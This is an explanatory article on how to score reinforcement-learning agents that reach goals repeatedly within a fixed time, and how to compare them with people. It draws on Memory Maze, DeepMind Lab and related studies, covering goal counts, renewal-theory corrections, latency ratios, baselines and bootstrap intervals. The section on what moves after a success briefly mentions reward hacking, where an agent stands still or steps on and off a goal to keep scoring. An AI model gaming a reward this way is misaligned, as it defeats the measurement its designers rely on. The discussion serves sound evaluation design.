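# Scoring Agents That Reach Goals Repeatedly in a Fixed Time, and Comparing Them with People

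## Episodes in which the goal can be reached many times

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a trained program, a robot, or a person using the same controls. Researchers often test agents in simulated environments such as mazes and video games, where a task can run thousands of times under the same rules. They commonly give the agent a fixed amount of time and count how often it reaches a goal. After each success, the simulation moves the agent or sets a new target, and the clock keeps running. Researchers use the count to say how close a program comes to human play, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the rules that produced it.

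These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A *step* is one round of observation and action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed so far. A *reward* is a number, very often zero, that the environment gives the agent after a step. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a fresh start to the time limit or, in some designs, an earlier end. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A *repeated-goal episode* has a fixed length and continues after each goal, so the agent can reach goals many times.

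### One episode of Memory Maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) introduced a test of this kind, Memory Maze, in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. They wanted an agent's performance to depend on memory more than on any other skill.

At the start of an episode, the program generates a random maze and places a few objects of different colours in it. The agent sees the maze as a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels and never receives a map. The colour of the border around the image indicates which object to find. According to the project documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *Memory Maze* page, the agent picks one of six actions at each step: do nothing, go forward, turn left, turn right, go forward while turning left, or go forward while turning right.

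The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it touches the object that matches the border's colour, and no reward otherwise, so the return equals the number of targets found. After each reward, the program draws the next target at random, the border changes to the new colour, and the agent continues from where it is. Touching an object of the wrong colour has no effect. The walls and objects stay in place until time runs out.

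The maze comes in four sizes, with more objects and a longer clock as the grid grows:

| Maze | Objects | Rooms | Steps per episode | Simulated time at 4 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 3 | 3–4 | 1,000 | 4 min 10 s |
| 11x11 | 4 | 4–6 | 2,000 | 8 min 20 s |
| 13x13 | 5 | 5–6 | 3,000 | 12 min 30 s |
| 15x15 | 6 | 9 | 4,000 | 16 min 40 s |

The figures in the table come from the original specification. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026), which still uses Memory Maze as its main benchmark, departs from that specification by describing all the smaller 3D mazes as holding three objects. Raw counts are not comparable across maze sizes. The largest maze gives the agent four times as many steps as the smallest, but each trip is longer and there are twice as many places to remember.

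### Ending at the first success, or carrying on

Some tests let the agent reach the goal repeatedly, but many end as soon as it succeeds. Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, used several of each kind to test a training method. In one of them, Fetch, a simulated robot gripper has to reach a position or bring an object to one. They set it up so that the agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and the episode then ends, which means the score for an episode is either 0 or 1.

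An episode that ends at the first success can still measure speed. In MiniGrid, a family of small two-dimensional grid worlds that Sohn and colleagues also used, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and the reward at the goal is

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ maximum steps).

An agent that arrives after 20 steps gets 0.82, and one that arrives after 60 gets 0.46. A grid world in *Learning Environment Examples*, a set of sample tasks from the game engine company Unity, has a similar effect because it subtracts 0.01 at every step. Rewarding speed is therefore not, by itself, a reason to let an episode continue after the agent reaches the goal.

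The two designs can share everything except the ending. kandouss, in *Goal cycle environments*, describes random maze tasks in which the episode ends either when the agent reaches the goal or after a fixed time limit, with the agent respawning at each success. (To *respawn* an agent or a collected target is to place it back in the environment after a goal.)

Continuing an episode after the first success produces more data. A run that stops at the first success yields one arrival time or one failure, while a Memory Maze run yields an arrival time for every target reached, and a competent player reaches a few dozen even in the smallest maze. These measurements are not independent, however, because all the arrivals in one episode happen in the same maze, and any long detours there slow all of them. Thirty arrivals in one maze give less information about mazes in general than one arrival in each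 of thirty mazes would, so a tester still needs many runs.

More importantly, a long episode can show whether the agent uses what it has learned since the episode began. In Memory Maze, every agent has to search for the first target. After that, an agent that remembers the layout can take the shortest path to each target, while an agent without memory has to wander until it sees the right object. Pasukonis and colleagues estimate that wandering makes each search several times longer.

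They also recorded one person playing ten episodes in each size of maze to check that the effect appears in practice, and plotted the average reward in successive blocks of 100 steps. The player collected little reward at first, while exploring, and then sped up. The slow phase lasted longer in the larger mazes, which they take to mean that the player had to see the objects several times before remembering where they were. One player is weak evidence about people in general, but the result is decent evidence that the task depends on memory, because otherwise the player would have had no reason to speed up.

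A test that stopped at the first target would have measured only the slow phase and encouraged different play. With only one goal to reach, an agent should go straight for it, as far as it can tell where the goal is, but if it has many goals ahead, it may do better to look into a side room early on because it can make up those steps later.

This design also helps training. Because every Memory Maze layout is random, the agent sometimes starts close to the object it needs and scores almost by accident. Pasukonis and colleagues argue that these easy points teach the agent to walk to a visible target, and that it can then improve by developing memory. They contrast this with older memory tests in which the agent always started far from the goal, so a low score might reflect poor exploration instead of poor memory.

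None of this works if the agent forgets everything at each goal. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *StateLinFormer*, gave navigation agents a long series of instructions inside one unchanging environment, a task they call Continual Object Navigation. Their own model carried its memory from one instruction to the next. They compared it with SPOC, which can take in only the last 100 steps, and they cleared SPOC's memory after every instruction because it had never trained on longer sequences. That was reasonable, but it meant that SPOC's long run was in effect a series of separate one-goal episodes in the same environment.

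The same experiment also compared two copies of one architecture. During training, one copy kept its memory from each batch of data to the next, while the other started each batch with a blank memory. In unseen environments, the first copy succeeded more often the longer it had been there, while the second improved slightly at first and then got worse. Scoring only the opening instructions would have missed most of that difference.

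### What counts as reaching the goal, and what a mistake costs

The designer of a repeated-goal test has to set several rules, and two tests that both report "goals reached" can differ in all of them.

The most basic part of a repeated-goal task is the event that scores. In Memory Maze, the agent scores by touching the object of the right colour; seeing it or standing in the same room is not enough. The goal need not be a place. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform of first-person 3D tasks built on the engine of the video game Quake III Arena. In some of its levels, the agent plays laser tag and earns 1 point each time it brings an opponent's shield down to zero. This is also a repeated-goal task, but the score depends on aiming, pursuit and planning together, so a reader cannot tell from a low score which of them failed.

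The rule for mistakes matters just as much. In Memory Maze, an agent that goes to a wrong object loses only the time spent walking there. An agent that ignored the border colour and visited all three objects of a 9x9 maze in a loop would still touch the right one on every lap. Its count would be well above zero, though much lower than that of an agent that used the colour. In the Unity grid world, an agent that touches the wrong goal loses a full point and the episode ends, so the same strategy would do very badly.

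With penalties, an agent's return no longer shows how many goals it reached. In the simplest DeepMind Lab levels, the agent gathers fruit and receives a small reward for apples, a large one for melons and a small penalty for lemons. An agent with a middling return may have collected a few melons, or many apples and many lemons. If the purpose is to count successes, it is cleaner to make lost time the only consequence of a mistake, as in Memory Maze, or to report mistakes separately.

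### What moves after a success

Something has to change once the agent reaches the goal. If the agent and the target both stayed put, the agent could stand still, or step off and on again, and go on scoring. (Loopholes of this sort come up again under reward hacking.)

In Sohn and colleagues' published setup of DeepMind Lab's goal-location levels, each maze holds a single goal. At the start of an episode, the program places the agent and the goal at random and changes the maze's structure, colours and textures. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives a reward and respawns at a random location, and the episode continues. The agent's task is to get back to the goal as many times as it can within 1,350 steps in the small version of the level and 1,800 in the large one.

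In Memory Maze, by contrast, the agent stays where it is after each success and the target changes. The two rules require different kinds of memory. In the goal-location levels the agent has only one place to remember, but it is relocated after every success and has to work out its new position from what it sees. In Memory Maze the agent is never relocated, so it can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, but it has to remember between three and six places.

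How hard it is to recover from a random respawn depends on the scenery. Pasukonis and colleagues point out that DeepMind Lab shows a skyline behind the maze, which makes it trivial for an agent to tell where it is. The respawn therefore mostly tests whether the agent can get to a known place from anywhere. In a maze of bare, similar corridors, a random respawn would be a severe test of whether the agent can recognize where it is.

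Random respawning also makes scores depend partly on luck. One agent may land next to the goal several times in a row while an equally good one repeatedly lands far from it. Similarly, the next target in Memory Maze may be around the corner or across the maze. Much, but not all, of this luck averages out over a long episode.

A third option is to remove each target once the agent reaches it. Sohn and colleagues did this in a DeepMind Lab level with many objects, again with a limit of 1,800 steps. The agent then has no reason to return to a place where it has already scored. Memory helps it avoid those places, whereas in the goal-location levels memory helps it return to the goal. If the agent reaches every object, it can earn nothing more unless the level restarts. DeepMind Lab allows restarts within an episode, which its documentation for the levels defines as "one run with potentially many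 level restarts".

In some environments, one setting determines whether an episode continues after a goal. EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Locomotion* page documents a simulated soccer task with an option called terminate_on_goal. With the option off, a goal brings its reward and play restarts within the same episode. If two research teams reported results on "the soccer task" with this option set differently, their returns would not be comparable.

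### What stays fixed, and for how long

The DeepMind Lab paper by Beattie and colleagues describes three versions of a maze task and the best policy for each. The versions differ in whether the goal and the walls each stay in place for one episode or for all of them.

In the first version, the maze and the goal are the same in every episode, and only the agent's starting point changes. The agent can learn the route from every starting point during training, so the best policy follows that route without exploring.

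In the second, the maze is always the same, but the goal moves to a new place for each episode. The best policy is to search for the goal once, then use long-term knowledge of the maze to return from any location as fast as possible.

The last version generates a new maze for each three-minute episode, so the agent cannot reuse a layout it learned earlier. It should explore at the start, learn the layout quickly, and spend the rest of the time returning to the goal as often as it can.

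A high count in the first version is evidence about what the agent learned in training, possibly over millions of steps, while a high count in the last is evidence about what it learned in the past minute or two. In the second version, it is evidence about both. An observer would see much the same thing in all three, an agent running to a goal over and over. Memory Maze and the goal-location levels belong with the last version because they draw a new maze for each episode. The difference affects any comparison with people, because a person who sees a fixed maze for the first time is competing with a program that has already run through it many times. A new maze is new to both, even if the program has had far more practice with mazes of that type.

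A designer could go further and move the goal to a new place after every success. The agent could then reuse what it had learned about the walls, but not its memory of where the goal was. Memory Maze does not go this far, because its targets change but always come from the same few fixed places. Continual Object Navigation is similar. Its series of goals has no set end, goals can repeat, and the agent learns its next goal only after the current one has ended, so it cannot plan a round trip.

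### A time limit for each goal

In Memory Maze only the episode has a time limit, so an agent looking for the blue object keeps searching until it finds it or the episode ends. An agent that knows exactly where two of three objects are will reach those quickly, but may lose hundreds of steps when the border shows the third colour.

Chen and colleagues also limited the number of steps an agent could spend on each goal. Agents had 5,000 steps in each of 16 test environments. Each instruction could take at most 500 steps in a simple grid maze, or 1,000 in ProcTHOR, a set of realistic simulated interiors. When an agent failed, Chen and colleagues recorded the full limit as its time and moved it on to the next instruction. Every agent therefore faced at least ten instructions in the grid maze and five in ProcTHOR.

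The 500-step limit keeps one long search from using up the run, but it also affects the average time. In the grid maze, the model that kept its memory during training succeeded on 77% of instructions and took 189 steps on average, including failures. The 23% of failures, at 500 steps each, account for 115 of the 189. Assuming that both published figures cover the same instructions, the successful searches averaged about 96 steps. The same calculation gives about 108 for the copy trained without lasting memory, which succeeded 64% of the time and averaged 249 steps. So the two models differ by 60 steps in the published average but by only about 12 when they find the target. Most of the advantage comes from failing less often, and its size in steps depends on the limit. If the limit had been 1,000 and the same searches had failed, the gap would have been wider.

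An agent that finishes quickly also gets through more instructions before its 5,000 steps run out. The extra instructions come late in the run, when it already knows the building, so its average includes a larger share of easy searches than a slow agent's does. This is fair if the aim is to measure total work done in the time allowed. To compare search skill, it would be better to compare the agents instruction by instruction.

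### What the clock counts

Episode lengths are given in steps, frames, seconds or actions, and converting between these units requires further information, such as how many steps the agent takes per second. DeepMind Lab sets episode length in seconds, with a default of 90. The 1,350 steps of the small goal-location level would last exactly 90 seconds at 15 steps a second, but 135 seconds at 10.

The number of frames often differs from the number of actions because agents commonly hold one action for several frames. The sample code in the DeepMind Lab paper advances the game by four frames for each action. Sohn and colleagues did the same in their experiments with Atari video games, so their time limits need the same careful reading. An agent that acts on every frame makes four times as many decisions in the same game time. It can steer more finely, but it has to remember across four times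 as many steps to cover the same period.

Even scores per step may not be comparable between environments, because a step can cover more ground in one than in another. Burchi and colleagues built a flat, two-dimensional version of Memory Maze with the same four grid sizes, range of rooms and episode lengths (1,000 to 4,000 steps). Their agent sees a small patch of the map from above and moves up, down, left or right without having to turn first. A player who always takes the shortest path can reach 3.5 to 4 times as many targets there as in the 3D original. Comparing goals per 1,000 steps across the two versions would therefore make agents in the flat one seem far better at remembering, when the difference is mostly that each step takes them further.

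The choice between steps and seconds also determines whether computing time counts against the agent. DeepMind Lab waits after each observation until the agent supplies its next action, so a slow program gets as many actions as a fast one. A person playing in real time loses game time with every hesitation. This difference hardly mattered for small, fast programs, but newer methods do much more computing between steps. Burchi and colleagues improve their agents by continuing to train them during the episode. With one of these agents, a 4,000-step episode in the largest 3D maze took about 39 minutes to run but represented under 17 minutes of movement. If the episode had been limited to that much real time, the agent would have run out of time less than halfway through.

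## From an episode to a score: goal counts, rates and times between goals

The simplest score for a repeated-goal episode is the *goal count*, N(T), the number of goals the agent reaches by step T. In Memory Maze, it equals the return. The *rate* is N(T)/T, the number of goals per step. The *times between goals* also show when the agent reached each goal. If the agent reaches its goals at steps S₁, S₂, S₃, …, the first time is X₁ = S₁, and each later time is the gap since the previous goal, so X₂ = S₂ − S₁. The count N(T) is the largest n for which X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ ≤ T.

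Rates help when episodes differ in length. Pasukonis and colleagues recorded a human player who found an average of 26.4 targets per episode in the smallest maze and 67.7 in the largest, where episodes were longer. But the player took an average of 59 steps to find each target in the largest maze, where the trips are also longer, and only 38 in the smallest.

An average time per target also doesn't show how the times varied over the episode. An agent that searches for a long time and then returns quickly can have the same average as one that keeps a steady pace.

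### A slow first search and quick returns

Suppose an agent needs a steps to reach its first goal and b steps for each later one. After the first goal, T − a steps remain, which is enough for (T − a)/b more goals. So, for any T of at least a,

N ≈ 1 + (T − a)/b.

The real count is a whole number, so this value has to be rounded down. The same formula can be written as

N ≈ T/b − (a − b)/b.

Here T/b is the number of goals the agent would reach if it moved at its quick pace from the start. The slow first search reduces that number by (a − b)/b, however long the episode lasts.

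Agent A needs 200 steps for its first goal and 20 for each later one, so it reaches 180/20 = 9 fewer goals than if the first had also taken 20 steps. Agent B learns nothing during the episode and always needs about 24.4 steps per goal (exactly 1,000/41).

| Time limit (steps) | Goals, agent A | Goals, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 91 | 82 |
| 4,000 | 191 | 164 |

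The agents behave the same way in every row, but which one wins depends on the time limit. B scores 25% more than A at 500 steps, while A scores 11% more than B at 2,000. If c is the steady agent's time per goal, A overtakes B at T = c(a − b)/(c − b), which here is 24.4 × 180/4.4, or about 1,000 steps.

Reporting rates does not solve this, because A's rate rises with the step limit, from 32 goals per 1,000 steps at a limit of 500 to 45.5 at a limit of 2,000, and it keeps rising towards 50. Plotting N(t) for every t up to the limit is more useful and requires no extra runs. The plot shows the result a shorter test would have given, provided the agent would not have explored less if it had known the episode was shorter.

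### When the times vary at random

Real search times vary, even for an agent that learns nothing. *Renewal theory*, a branch of probability, deals with events that follow one another after random gaps. Its basic model assumes that the gaps are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution whatever the earlier gaps were. If the gaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and T is large, then

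E[N(T)] ≈ T/μ + (σ² − μ²)/(2μ²),

where E[N(T)] is the average count over many episodes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Renewal Processes*, a chapter of university course notes, contains the pieces of a short derivation:

1. Let the clock run past T until the agent finishes the search it is on. It has then completed N(T) + 1 searches.
2. By a result known as Wald's equality, the average total time of these searches is μ × (E[N(T)] + 1).
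3. That total is also T plus the time left in the last search, which averages about (σ² + μ²)/(2μ) when T is large.
4. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for E[N(T)] gives the formula.

If every search takes equally long, σ is zero and the correction is −1/2, because on average the episode ends halfway through a search. If σ equals μ, the correction is zero. If σ is twice μ, the correction is +1.5. Irregular times can push the count above T/μ because an occasional very long search raises μ, but the episode often ends before the agent has spent all that time on it.

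The correction approaches a constant only if the variance of the gaps is finite. Imomov and Rizaqulov (2026), in *Second-Order Renewal Asymptotics in the Finite-Variance Regularly Varying Regime*, give the same constant plus one, because they count the starting moment as an event. They also describe earlier work on gaps with a finite mean but infinite variance, where the difference between the expected count and T/μ keeps growing with T. An agent that sometimes gets stuck for a very long time could come close to this case.

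A renewal process assumes that the times between events are independent and identically distributed. Learning within the episode violates both assumptions. An agent with useful memory takes longer on its first search than on later ones, so the times are not identically distributed. They are also not independent, because what the agent sees on one trip can shorten the next, and an awkward layout lengthens many trips.

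Agent A shows how large the error can be. Its 41 times between goals in a 1,000-step episode have a mean of 24.4 and a standard deviation of about 28. From these values, the renewal formula predicts about 82 goals in 2,000 steps, the same as B's count, but A reaches 91.

A *delayed renewal process* corrects part of this by giving the first gap its own distribution. If the first gap has mean a and the later ones have mean b and standard deviation σ, the expected count is about

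1 + (T − a)/b + (σ² − b²)/(2b²),

which is the simple model plus the renewal correction. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the long-run rate of such a process does not depend on the first gap at all. This is true of A, whose rate approaches one goal per 20 steps, but at 1,000 steps the first search still cancels A's whole advantage. The delayed model also assumes that all learning ends at the first goal. In Memory Maze, the agent has to find between three and six objects for the first time, so the learning is spread over several searches.

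### Separating finding from returning

Some researchers report the time an agent takes to first find the goal separately from the time it takes to return. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) does this for agents in DeepMind Lab mazes, using a measure called *Latency 1:>1*, which gives the average time to the first goal and the average time to later ones. The agent respawned at a new place after each goal, as in the goal-location levels. Each maze kept the same layout, but in some mazes the goal moved between episodes.

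Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, turned it into a single ratio, which requires at least two goals in the episode:

Latency 1:>1 = first time ÷ mean later time = (N − 1)S₁/(S_N − S₁).

Agent A has a ratio of 10 and agent B has a ratio of 1. In the simple model, the ratio minus 1 is the number of goals an agent loses to its first search, which is 9 for A.

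An agent can have a high ratio without being good. The table below gives some of Mirowski and colleagues' averages and the ratios calculated from them. The I-maze has four arms, with the goal hidden in one of them. "LSTM A3C" is a fairly simple agent with memory. "Nav A3C+D2" has a second layer of memory and additional inputs, and also learned to estimate depth from what it saw.

| Maze | Agent | First goal | Later goals | Ratio |
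|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | LSTM A3C | 15.3 s | 3.2 s | 4.8 |
| I-maze | Nav A3C+D2 | 8.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 |
| Small maze, goal moves each episode | Nav A3C+D2 | 14.0 s | 7.1 s | 2.0 |
| Large maze, goal moves each episode | Nav A3C+D2 | 15.4 s | 15.0 s | 1.0 |

In the I-maze, the simpler agent was slower both at finding the goal and at returning to it, but it has the higher ratio because its first search was so slow. Reports should therefore always give both times alongside the ratio. A ratio near 1 is also ambiguous, because the agent may have forgotten where the goal was or known from the start, as it would if the goal had stayed in one place throughout training.

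Averaging the ratio over episodes biases it upward, because dividing by a small, noisy average sometimes produces a very large number. If an agent has no memory and is equally likely to find the goal at every moment, its first and later times have the same average, so the ratio should be 1. But over episodes with N goals, the ratio averages (N − 1)/(N − 2), which is 1.5 for four goals and about 1.13 for ten. It is safer to average the first times and the later times separately and then divide.

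Returning faster than one searched is also a low standard, since a route can be much shorter than the first search and still be poor. Dhiman and colleagues therefore added *distance-inefficiency*:

distance-inefficiency = total distance travelled ÷ total shortest distance.

Both totals leave out the search for the first goal, since an agent cannot take the shortest path to a place it does not know. A value of 1 means the agent took the shortest route every time, and a value of 2 means it travelled twice as far as necessary. The shortest distance is an approximation, counted along the blocks of the maze, so an agent that cuts corners could in principle score slightly below 1. The measure also ignores time, so an agent that stands still for 100 steps and then takes the shortest path still scores 1.

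### Had the maze agents learned to plan routes?

Mirowski and colleagues reported that their agents approached human-level performance even in mazes where the goal often moved. In the large maze, however, Nav A3C+D2 took about as long to return to the goal as to find it, though it scored highest of the agents they tested, at 59% of a professional game player's score. None of the agents returned to the goal there faster than they had first found it. The researchers attributed this to the maze's size and difficulty.

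Dhiman and colleagues examined this more closely with a simplified version of one of Mirowski and colleagues' agents. They generated 1,100 random mazes and kept 100 out of training. Each episode lasted 1,200 steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for each apple it collected in the maze, and lost 0.2 for touching a wall. After every goal it respawned in the same maze, and the goal stayed in the same place until the episode ended.

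They made the task harder in five stages by letting the starting point, the goal and finally the maze vary. They tested every stage on the same ten mazes.

| Goal | Starting point | Maze | Latency 1:>1 | Distance-inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Uninformative | Close to 1 |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Uninformative | Close to 1 |
| New each episode | Fixed | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
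| New each episode | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| New each episode | Random | Varies | Close to 1 | Large |

When the goal never moved, the agent took nearly the shortest path, which it could have learned during training. When the goal moved but the maze stayed the same, the agent returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, though not by the best route. When trained on 1,000 mazes, it no longer returned faster, even though the ten test mazes were among those 1,000.

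The result was the same in the 100 new mazes. Agents trained on 100 mazes reached the goal more often than agents trained on 10, but training on 500 or 1,000 brought no significant further gain. The times and distances never showed that the agents were using what they had learned about the maze. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned a way of exploring that works reasonably well in an average maze. The goal count alone would have suggested that the agents had become better at navigating, when they had only become better at searching.

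They then put the agent that had trained on 1,000 mazes into two very simple ones, each with two routes to the goal. Over 100 episodes, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one (± 12.8 percentage points) and 42.6% in the other (± 35.1). In the first maze, it went in whichever direction it was facing. The second result is too uncertain to show much on its own.

The study is good evidence that this agent did not plan routes in unfamiliar mazes. The bias in averaged ratios cannot explain the result, because it raises them, and they were still close to 1. But Dhiman and colleagues tested only one design, without the velocity input that Mirowski and colleagues had included in theirs, so the result does not show that learned agents in general cannot plan such routes. The result is also old, and in the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, one agent did improve with time in unfamiliar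 environments.

### Following the pace through the episode

Latency 1:>1 treats everything after the first goal as one phase, but learning may continue long after that goal. A *within-episode learning curve* shows the goal rate at each stage of the episode. To draw one, researchers usually divide the episode into equal blocks of steps, count the goals in each block, and average over episodes. The rising plot for Memory Maze's human player is one such curve, with blocks of 100 steps. An agent with no memory should produce a roughly flat curve.

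The blocks need to be fairly wide. At 26.4 targets per 1,000 steps, the player found about 2.6 targets per 100-step block on average, so the ten episodes together give only about 26 targets for each block. That count could easily vary by around 20% from block to block by chance.

Plotting the average time taken to reach each successive goal can make an agent appear to learn when it doesn't. Suppose an agent always needs 20 steps per goal in an easy maze and 40 in a hard one. In 1,000 steps, it reaches 50 goals in the easy maze and 25 in the hard one. The average time is 30 steps for each of the first 25 goals and then drops to 20, only because the hard maze contributes nothing after goal 25. Counting goals in blocks of steps avoids this problem, because every episode contributes to every block.

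A tester who cares only about performance in a familiar maze can leave out the early part of the episode. In a separate test of how well a model's memory represented the maze, Pasukonis and colleagues scored only the last 500 of 1,000 steps. Under the same rule, agent A would beat agent B by 25 goals to 21 in a 1,000-step episode, although their totals are equal. The tester should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, since they could otherwise pick one that favours a preferred agent.

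### Searches that the clock cuts off

When time runs out, the agent is usually in the middle of a search. That search adds nothing to the goal count, however close the agent was to the goal. This rarely matters when the count is 40, but it makes a large difference when the count is 2 and the agent was a few steps from a third goal.

Dropping unfinished searches biases the times between goals and makes the agent look faster than it is, because a long search is more likely than a short one to be under way when the clock stops. In a long renewal process whose searches have mean length μ and standard deviation σ, the search under way at a given moment lasts μ + σ²/μ on average, which is twice μ when σ equals μ.

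The bias is worst for agents that often fail. In Mirowski and colleagues' large maze with a moving goal, Nav A3C+D2 reached the goal at least once in 79 of 100 episodes, taking 15.4 seconds on average to reach it the first time. An agent with no memory reached it at least once in 93 of 100 episodes, but took 27.3 seconds on average. These averages leave out episodes in which the agent never reached the goal, so they cover different episodes for each agent, and the gap between the agents may be smaller than it looks.

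One remedy is to count an unfinished search at its time limit, as Chen and colleagues did, but the average then depends on the limit. Another is survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that can treat an unfinished search as having taken at least as long as the time observed. At a minimum, a report should give the number of episodes with no goal and the number with only one, because Latency 1:>1 is undefined for both.

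### How much scores vary

Even in a single maze, an agent's count will differ from one episode to the next. Billiard, Bansaye and Chazottes (2017), in *Rejuvenating Functional Responses with Renewal Theory*, give the standard approximation. If the times between goals are independent and identically distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the count over a long episode of length T roughly follows a bell curve with mean T/μ and variance Tσ²/μ³. The standard deviation of the count is therefore about σ/μ times the square root of its mean, which makes low scores much noisier relative to their size. If σ equals μ, an agent that averages 100 goals will typically be off by 10, or 10%, and one that averages 4 will be off by 2, or 50%. The bell curve is also a poor approximation for low scores.

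Differences between mazes also add to the variation in scores. Pasukonis and colleagues give a standard error for the human player's average over ten episodes, which is 1.6 targets in the smallest maze and 4.0 in the largest. Multiplying by √10 gives the standard deviation of single-episode scores, about 5 and 13 targets. Random timing with σ equal to μ would produce a standard deviation of about 5 in the smallest maze and 8 in the largest, so the largest maze probably has another source of variation. Some layouts may be harder than others, but lapses of concentration or a few very long searches would have the same effect, and ten episodes allow only a rough estimate of the spread.

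This matters when deciding how to spend a testing budget. If a tester runs K episodes in each of M mazes, the variance of the average count is

(variance between mazes)/M + (variance within a maze)/(M × K).

Running more episodes in the same mazes reduces only the second term. For a fixed total number of episodes, using a new maze for each one is best.

Average steps per goal are also harder to convert into an average goal count when mazes differ in difficulty. An agent that needs 20 steps per goal in one maze and 40 in another reaches 50 and 25 goals in 1,000 steps, an average of 37.5. Dividing 1,000 by its average of 30 steps per goal gives about 33.

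Scores also vary because two runs of the same training method, with different random numbers, can produce agents of different skill. Testing one trained agent for a thousand episodes measures that agent precisely, but provides very little information about how skilled the next agent trained by the same method would be. Pasukonis and colleagues trained five agents with each method and reported the standard deviation across the five. In the 11x11 maze, a version of the training method Dreamer averaged 31.4 ± 3.1 targets, and IMPALA, another method, averaged 28.2 ± 0.3. Dividing these standard deviations by √5 gives standard errors of about 1.4 and 0.1. A 95% interval for the difference then runs from just below 0 to about 7 targets, so Dreamer's lead is plausible but uncertain.

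The "±" beside the human score in the same results is the standard error given above, so it does not measure variation between training runs or between people.

Averaging only the best runs overstates what a typical run achieves. Mirowski and colleagues trained each kind of agent 64 times with randomly chosen settings and averaged the top five. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a method can do after careful tuning, but some of the top five may have ranked that high by luck.

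### A bootstrap interval over episodes

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, without assuming a bell curve or a renewal process. For the average goal count of one agent over n episodes, each in its own maze, it works as follows:

1. Draw n counts at random from the n observed counts, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
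2. Calculate the average of the drawn counts.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. These are the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose ten episodes gave counts of 18, 21, 23, 24, 26, 27, 28, 30, 32 and 35. (These numbers are invented, but their average is 26.4, like the human player's in the smallest maze.) The bootstrap averages have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 23.4 to 29.4. This is somewhat too narrow because there are only ten episodes. The standard t-distribution interval, which allows for small samples, runs from 22.7 to 30.1.

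The tester must draw whole episodes. Resampling the 264 individual times between goals would treat them as independent, which they are not, and would usually make the confidence interval too narrow. If several episodes share a maze, the tester should draw mazes and keep each maze's episodes together. For Latency 1:>1 or distance-inefficiency, the tester has to recalculate the whole measure from each set of drawn episodes.

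Testing two agents in the same mazes makes them easier to compare. The tester can calculate the difference between their scores in each maze and resample those differences. A hard maze lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out.

For a claim about a training method, the tester should first draw training runs and then episodes within each chosen run. Five runs are very few for this purpose, because the first draw can produce only 126 different sets of five, and resampling can't show how a sixth run would have turned out.

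## Finding the lowest and highest scores the task allows

A count of 28 targets in Memory Maze can be a good or poor score, depending on the size of the maze. In the smallest maze, a player who knows the layout and always takes the shortest path reaches about 35 targets, so 28 is 80% of the maximum. In the largest maze, the same player reaches about 88, so 28 is less than a third of the maximum. The lowest score matters too, because an agent that has learned nothing useful will still reach some targets by accident.

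### What an agent scores without skill

The low reference score that is easiest to measure is the *random baseline*, the score of a policy that picks its actions at random. It shows how much an agent scores by chance. In a first-person maze this is probably very little, since random turns and steps tend to keep the agent near its starting point.

A scripted player sets a slightly higher floor, roughly the score a player can earn by walking competently without looking for anything. Pasukonis and colleagues wrote one to collect data. It planned its routes on a map but walked to randomly chosen points, ignoring the border colour. It earned a reward only once or twice per 1,000 steps in data from the smallest and largest mazes, according to the project's documentation on PyPI, a public library of Python software.

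At that rate, the scripted player would reach four to eight targets in a 4,000-step episode. In 2022, the standard version of Dreamer averaged 4.1 in the largest maze. That is no better than walking at random, though it could be mistaken for a small amount of skill.

The same problem affects other measures. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict where the walls were from a model's memory. It was right about 94.0% of the cells in the smallest maze and 80.5% in the largest, but a fixed guess, the same for every maze, scores 80.8% and 78.3%. The network therefore achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over guessing in the smallest maze, and only 10% in the largest.

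### What an agent scores without memory

An agent without memory can learn to see, steer and search, but it chooses each action only from what it observes at that moment. Comparing it with a similar agent that has memory shows what memory adds.

*Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) provides an early example, using a simplified version of a water maze for rodents. The agent had to find an invisible platform in a circular pool. After five steps on the platform, it respawned at a random place while the platform stayed put, and this continued for 200 steps. The agent without memory learned a limited search strategy but couldn't use what it had found to return to the platform, so its score measured how well an agent could do by searching alone.

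This floor can be well above the random baseline. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) includes a memory-free agent in its tests on POPGym, a collection of small memory tasks. In one of these, Concentration, several older agents with memory did no better than the memory-free one. Someone who had compared them only with random play would have concluded that they were remembering.

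In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the floor score for two repeated-goal tasks. Their agent, RSM, keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and a short summary of everything earlier. They also trained a version without the summary.

- In Key-to-Door, the agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door, over and over. In 500 steps, RSM opened 29.1 doors and the version without a summary opened 2.0.
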